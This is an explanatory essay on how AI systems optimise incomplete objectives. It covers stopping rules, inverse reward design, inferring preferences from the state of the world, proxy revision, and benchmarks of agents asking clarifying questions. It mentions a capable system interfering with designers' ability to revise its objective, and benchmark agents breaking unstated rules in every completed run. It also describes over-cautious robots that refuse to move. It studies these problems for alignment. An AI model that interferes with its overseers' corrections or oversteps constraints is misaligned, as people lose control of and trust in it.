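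They derive a stopping rule from geometry. Picture the proxy and the true reward as two arrows, each pointing in the direction that increases it fastest, and suppose the angle between them is at most $\theta$. If the next step makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy's arrow, the proxy rises at $\cos\varphi$ times its fastest possible rate. The true arrow could be a further $\theta$ away. The step is sure not to reduce true reward only if $\varphi + \theta$ is no more than 90 degrees, which is equivalent to

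$$\cos\varphi \ge \sin\theta.$$

The system therefore stops when the proxy's rate of improvement falls below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum. This rule doesn't require anyone to observe the true reward.

The rule works well on the recommender system, where the angle between revenue plus quality and the sum of all four features is 45 degrees, so the threshold is about 71% of the fastest rate. From $(4,4,4,4)$ the proxy rises at the full rate until the spare attention runs out. The rate then drops to 57%, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops the system there, with a true utility of 19.66. If the designers had thought the angle was only 30 degrees, the system would have continued until diversity and well-being fell to about 3.5, leaving a true utility of 19.32.

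In the simulations the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle might fall. If the angle is larger than the designers believe, the rule can do as badly as not stopping at all.

Neth considers a more informal version, in which people watch whether things are getting better or worse and stop the system when they get worse. He finds this plausible for public policy, and for AI if the system lets people switch it off. But he objects that people have to know when true utility is falling, which is hard if it depends on things they can't measure or if the effects are slow to appear. A recommender might finish optimising within a week, while the harm to its community might take a year to show up in surveys. Even when people notice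 a decline, something else may have caused it, and stopping the system could then make matters worse.

The rule from Karwowski and colleagues does not require monitoring true utility, but choosing $\theta$ takes much the same knowledge. Designers who had never thought about diversity or well-being would believe their proxy was exact and set $\theta$ to zero. The threshold would then also be zero, and the system would continue until it had used up both diversity and well-being.

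## Finding out what the objective left out

Impact penalties and stopping rules can limit the damage from an omission, but they don't give the system information about what people wanted. Other remedies try to supply it. The system can infer it from the circumstances in which somebody wrote the objective, or from how people keep their surroundings. It can also query people directly, and designers can revise the objective as they see the results.

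### Reading an objective in context

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a stated reward as evidence of what its designer wants rather than a definition of it. Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind and make sure it works in those. The reward is therefore good evidence of what they want in those situations, but may be no evidence of what they want in others.

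"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, who is programming a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. She writes a reward that makes it hurry and prefer dirt. Later the robot meets lava, which she never considered. If her reward happens not to penalise lava, a robot that follows the reward exactly as written will drive straight into it.

A route $\xi$ has the reward $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ counts the cells of each terrain on the route and $w$ holds the value of each terrain. Let $w^*$ be Alice's true values, $\tilde w$ the values she wrote down and $\tilde M$ the training map she had in mind. The method assumes that she was likely to write a reward that produces good behaviour on that map:

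$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, E\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right).$$

The expectation is over the routes that a robot following $\tilde w$ would take on the training map, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. The robot combines this likelihood with its prior beliefs to work out which true values are plausible.

Suppose the training map offers a path of six dirt cells and a short cut of four grass cells. Each dirt cell scores $-1$, and Alice's reward sends the robot along the dirt. If each grass cell also scored $-1$, the short cut would have been better, with a total of $-4$ against $-6$. If each grass cell scored $-3$, the short cut would have been much worse, at $-12$. With $\beta = 1$ and only two rewards to choose from, one for each path, Alice would pick the dirt reward 12% of the time in the first case and 99.8% in the second. A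 robot that initially gave the two grass scores equal probability would now be 89% sure that grass scores $-3$.

Neither path crosses lava, so Alice would have been equally likely to write this reward whatever lava was worth. Seeing the reward therefore doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

Suppose the robot is then placed on a new map where the target is worth 20. The direct route crosses four dirt cells and two lava cells, while a detour crosses ten dirt cells. The robot assigns equal probability to a lava cell being worth $-20$, 0 or 20. These values average to zero, so the direct route has an expected value of 16, compared with 10 for the detour. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore still drives through the lava, even though its probabilities reflect its uncertainty about what lava is worth.

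Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a set of plausible values $w_i$ and choose the route that does best in the worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \min_i\, w_i^\top \phi(\xi).$$

The direct route could be worth as little as $-24$, so the robot takes the detour. In simulations on simple maps, this approach reliably kept the robot off the lava. It worked less well when the robot identified terrain with a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target, so that each lava cell was labelled as one of those.

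### When caution becomes paralysis

The robot avoids lava because it is unfamiliar, not because it is dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason.

If every route contains something new, the robot may not move at all. Suppose one of the ten dirt cells on the detour is now a puddle, which was also missing from the training map and could be worth $-20$. The detour's worst case is then $20 - 9 - 20 = -9$. Staying put scores 0, so the robot doesn't move. Real places nearly always contain something that the designer's tests didn't.

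The result depends partly on the baseline each plan is compared with. If the baseline is staying at the start, as here, a very uncertain robot stays there. The researchers got better results when the baseline was the robot's typical behaviour in training, which makes the robot look for a route like the ones it already knows. They thought this worked because their test maps were much like the training map.

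The method would help the owner of the paperclip factory if the factory stocked only 1 mm wire when the owner asked for as many clips as possible. The request would then be no evidence about other thicknesses, so a cautious system would keep using 1 mm wire when thinner wire arrived. But if thin wire had been in the storeroom all along and the owner just hadn't thought about it, the method would backfire. Following the request would have meant making thin clips in the setting the owner wrote it for, so the system would treat the request as evidence that the owner wanted thin clips. The method would fail in the same way on Dantzig's diet, because the bouillon cubes were in his data from the start.

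The robot also needs to start with a range of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. If it described terrain only by colour, for example, there might be no weighted sum of colour values that penalised only lava.

### What an unbroken vase reveals

People's surroundings contain evidence too. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still whole, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

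To make this precise, the robot considers every past that could have led to the room's present state $s_0$. For each set of values $\theta$ that Alice might have, it adds up the probabilities of those pasts:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta).$$

It then looks for the values that make the present state most likely, assuming that Alice usually acts on her values but sometimes makes mistakes.

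Suppose that if Alice didn't care about the vase, she would walk through it on half of her crossings. The chance of it still being whole after ten crossings would then be one in 1,024. If she did care, it would almost certainly be whole. A robot that was undecided at first and found the vase whole would be 67% sure that she cares after one crossing and 99.9% sure after ten. By the same reasoning, a robot could decide to leave the guard on the factory's cutting machine in place, because workers who wanted a faster line could have removed it long ago.

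Unlike an impact penalty, this approach can identify changes that people want. In one test, a toy train stops unless somebody gives it a new battery. Relative reachability penalised using up a battery, so a robot with that penalty let the train stop when the stated reward didn't mention the train. The robot that reasoned about the past detected that one battery was gone and the train was running, so it delivered the next battery. It also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, since a wish to get rid of them would explain the missing one almost as well as a wish to keep the train running.

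Shah and colleagues report several failures:

- When the vase stood far from any path Alice would have taken, it would have survived whether she cared or not. The robot learned nothing about it and broke it. Oddly, a robot that didn't know where Alice had started did better, because it considered pasts in which she would have had to walk around the vase.
- The robot has to assume how long Alice has been there. If it thinks she has taken only one or two steps, it learns very little. If it thinks she has had 100 steps and sees only two apples in her basket, it decides that she doesn't much want apples. Overestimating the time did no harm to what it learned about things to avoid.
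- Alice's inferred values tend to favour leaving everything as it is, while her instructions usually ask for a change. The robot adds the two together with a weight that somebody has to choose.
- People want oxygen in the air, but they didn't put it there. A method that looks for the results of human effort would miss this preference, which matters little for a household robot and could matter a great deal for a more powerful system.

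The robot worked out that Alice cared about vases, but the researchers had already put the number of broken vases in its handwritten list of features, so someone still had to list what might matter. The robot also knew exactly how its small world worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the handwritten features with learned ones, and a simulated robot reproduced a skill after seeing a single state from it. This removes some of the manual work, but copying a skill is a different task from noticing what not to break.

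### Revising the objective as work goes on

Dantzig corrected his diet by looking at each result and changing the problem. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* analyses this kind of revision. In its model, the designers see the current state at regular intervals and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. Each proxy can still include only some of the features.

To decide which ones to name, they need to know how much each feature matters at the moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of feature $i$ as

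$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial c/\partial s_i},$$

which is the true utility gained per unit of resource when the feature rises slightly. In the recommender example, true utility is the sum of the four features and the cost is the sum of their squares, so the sensitivity of a feature at level $s_i$ is $1/(2s_i)$. The scarcer a feature is, the more valuable a little extra of it becomes.

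The first result, Proposition 3, is that designers who want the best guarantee against the worst possible robot should switch it off at once. Such a robot could add a hundredth of a unit of revenue while destroying a hundred units of well-being, and this would count as progress on the proxy. If it destroys enough well-being for each unit of revenue, even a moment of this leaves people worse off, so no schedule of reviews is fast enough to rule out harm.

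The other results on revision therefore assume more about how the robot behaves. Theorem 3 assumes the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers an unmentioned feature only to free resources for the features in its proxy. Suppose the proxy includes the features with the strictly highest sensitivities and holds the rest at their current values when it calculates utility. Then, close enough to the starting state, any efficient change that raises the proxy also raises true utility. This is because the robot moves resources from features where they add little utility to features where they add more.

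Here is one revision with numbers. While maximising revenue plus quality, the recommender passes through a state with 7 units of each and only 1 unit each of diversity and well-being. Revenue and quality have a sensitivity of 1/14, or about 0.07, and the neglected pair have a sensitivity of 0.5. The designers therefore replace the proxy with diversity plus well-being. If the robot takes equally from revenue and quality, this is what follows:

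| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (revision) | 1.00 | 16.00 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 19.48 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 20.00 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 19.66 |
| 0 | 7.07 | 14.14 |

The revision raises true utility until all four features reach 5, where their sensitivities are equal and true utility is at its maximum. If nobody intervenes, the robot continues until there is no revenue or quality left, which is just as bad as the outcome the old proxy was leading to. The guarantee of steady improvement therefore also requires the robot to move slowly relative to how often the designers review the proxy. A recommender that finishes optimising in two days will have passed the best state long before a weekly meeting. The designers must also remain able to change the proxy, and a capable system might have reasons to interfere with that.

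Proposition 5 shows that combining revision of the proxy with a freeze on every unmentioned feature reaches the best state. The proxy now includes both the most and the least sensitive features. It must include the least sensitive ones because the robot has to take resources from some feature, and it may no longer take them from unmentioned ones.

Suppose revenue starts at 8, quality and diversity at 4 each, and well-being at 2, for a total of 18. The designers first name revenue and well-being, and the robot evens them out at 5.83 each, which raises the total to 19.66. They then pair revenue with quality, which brings both to 5 and the total to 19.83. Pairing diversity with well-being also brings both to 5, and the total reaches its maximum of 20. The process may take many more rounds in other cases. The proof assumes that true utility is concave, that the cost function is convex, and that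 the compactness condition behind Theorem 2 holds.

### Measuring what nobody could measure

Neth objects that this remedy assumes away the original problem, which was that people can't measure everything they care about. Any feature might become the most sensitive one, so the designers must be able to measure all of them. If they can, it is unclear why they need a proxy. Working out sensitivities also requires knowing how true utility responds to each feature, and Proposition 5 has the earlier problem of requiring designers to freeze features that nobody can measure.

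The objection is a little less damaging if measurement is expensive rather than impossible. To choose the next proxy, the designers need only know which features are most neglected, and they might learn from an annual survey that well-being is poor. But once well-being is in the proxy, the robot needs a measure of it to maximise, and an annual survey is a poor guide to what to recommend this afternoon. The designers would probably use something quicker, such as how often people complain, which would be another proxy with its own omissions.

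A feature that nobody has thought of won't appear in the ranking. But Neth accepts the broader lesson that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent it from failing.

### When a question is worth asking

A system that isn't sure what someone wants can ask. Inverse reward design would benefit from this, since a robot facing lava or a pot of gold could ask Alice instead of avoiding both.

Let $q$ be the chance that the system's best guess is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is, and $k$ the cost of a question that would settle the matter. Asking is worthwhile when

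$$qL > k.$$

If a wrong guess would waste an hour and answering a question takes two minutes, the user should want to be asked whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above about 3%. But the system has a reason to ask only if its own objective counts that loss. A system that maximises paperclips has no reason to ask what colour the owner would like, because no answer would help it make more.

Language-model agents often do have a reason to ask, because missing details make them fail. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig removed information from descriptions of real software problems, and an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that interacting with the user improved performance on incomplete software requests by up to 74%, but that models had trouble telling which requests were incomplete.

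In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how readily different models ask for missing information. They removed details from long tasks and gave each agent a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew them. These are the results for three of their five models on two sets of 100 requests. A request counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tool use: runs with a question | Tool use: success without and with questions | Software: runs with a question | Software: success without and with questions |
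|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

Asking questions helped a great deal on the tool-use tasks, but none of these models matched its success rate with complete instructions, which was between 87% and 100%. Sonnet was partly justified in not asking on the software tasks, because only 31 of those 100 requests left out information that agents always failed without, and Sonnet did better without asking than GPT-5.2 did. GPT-5.2 still gained 22 points there by asking, so the user could supply something it had been missing.

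### What questions cost the user

On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions as Sonnet. A language model reviewed the conversations and judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the runs where it asked any questions.

Pu and colleagues also changed what they told Sonnet about the user. When the user was described as working on other things but available, Sonnet asked 241 questions over 300 runs, and its average progress through the tasks rose by 23.8 percentage points. When the user was described as a very busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. So it kept about 70% of the benefit with about half the questions, which suggests that it tended to skip the less useful ones.

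The researchers list three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts people, delays the work until they reply, and erodes their trust. They count questions but don't measure any of these drawbacks. Their simulated user had no other work to do and couldn't get annoyed, so the study doesn't show whether a person would prefer the extra 7 points of progress or 117 fewer interruptions.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, because the extra answers brought in irrelevant material. Users also couldn't be expected to answer some of the questions, such as what was happening inside a program's cache. The researchers trained a small model to ask about things that affect success and users are likely to know. An agent using it solved as many of the incomplete problems as one using GPT-5's questions, with an average of 3.0 questions instead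 of 5.1. A language model played the user in this study too.

Telling a model to ask when necessary may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. They propose rewarding a question by how much the reply raises the log-probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the correct answer. If the reply raises that probability from 10% to 60%, the question earns $\log 6$, or about 1.8. A question such as "Can you tell me more?" earns nothing if the reply leaves the probability at 10%. A separate reward, based on whether the request was ambiguous, is meant to teach the model when to ask.

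### Rules that nobody mentioned

An agent can only ask about a gap it notices. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 tasks in several versions, each with a different kind of information missing or unclear. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), for a total of 20,160 runs.

Agents asked for information in 31.8% of runs when the request left out the goal, but in only 4.9% when it left out a constraint, such as which files were off limits. They completed 77.5% of the tasks with a missing constraint, slightly more than with full instructions, but they broke the unstated rule in every one of those completed runs. With full instructions, they kept to the rules in 98.7% of runs.

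The agents don't deserve all the blame, since a new employee might not guess every such rule either, and the tasks included tools that made the forbidden actions easy. But the pattern is what we would expect if agents ask mainly when they are stuck. An agent missing a constraint, unlike one missing a goal, can still finish the task, so it may see nothing to ask about.

The agents received no replies to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking by assuming that any agent that asked would then do as well as it had with full instructions. Under that assumption, the agents' questions would have raised success by 24.1 points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when a constraint was missing. The second gain is small mostly because the agents rarely asked when a constraint was missing. If they had asked about it every time, success would have risen from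 zero to about 76% under the same assumption.

How often an agent asked also depended on its harness. Across the incomplete versions, agents asked in an average of 26.6% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. So developers may be able to make an agent ask more often without retraining the model, though they would still have to get it to ask about rules it doesn't know exist.
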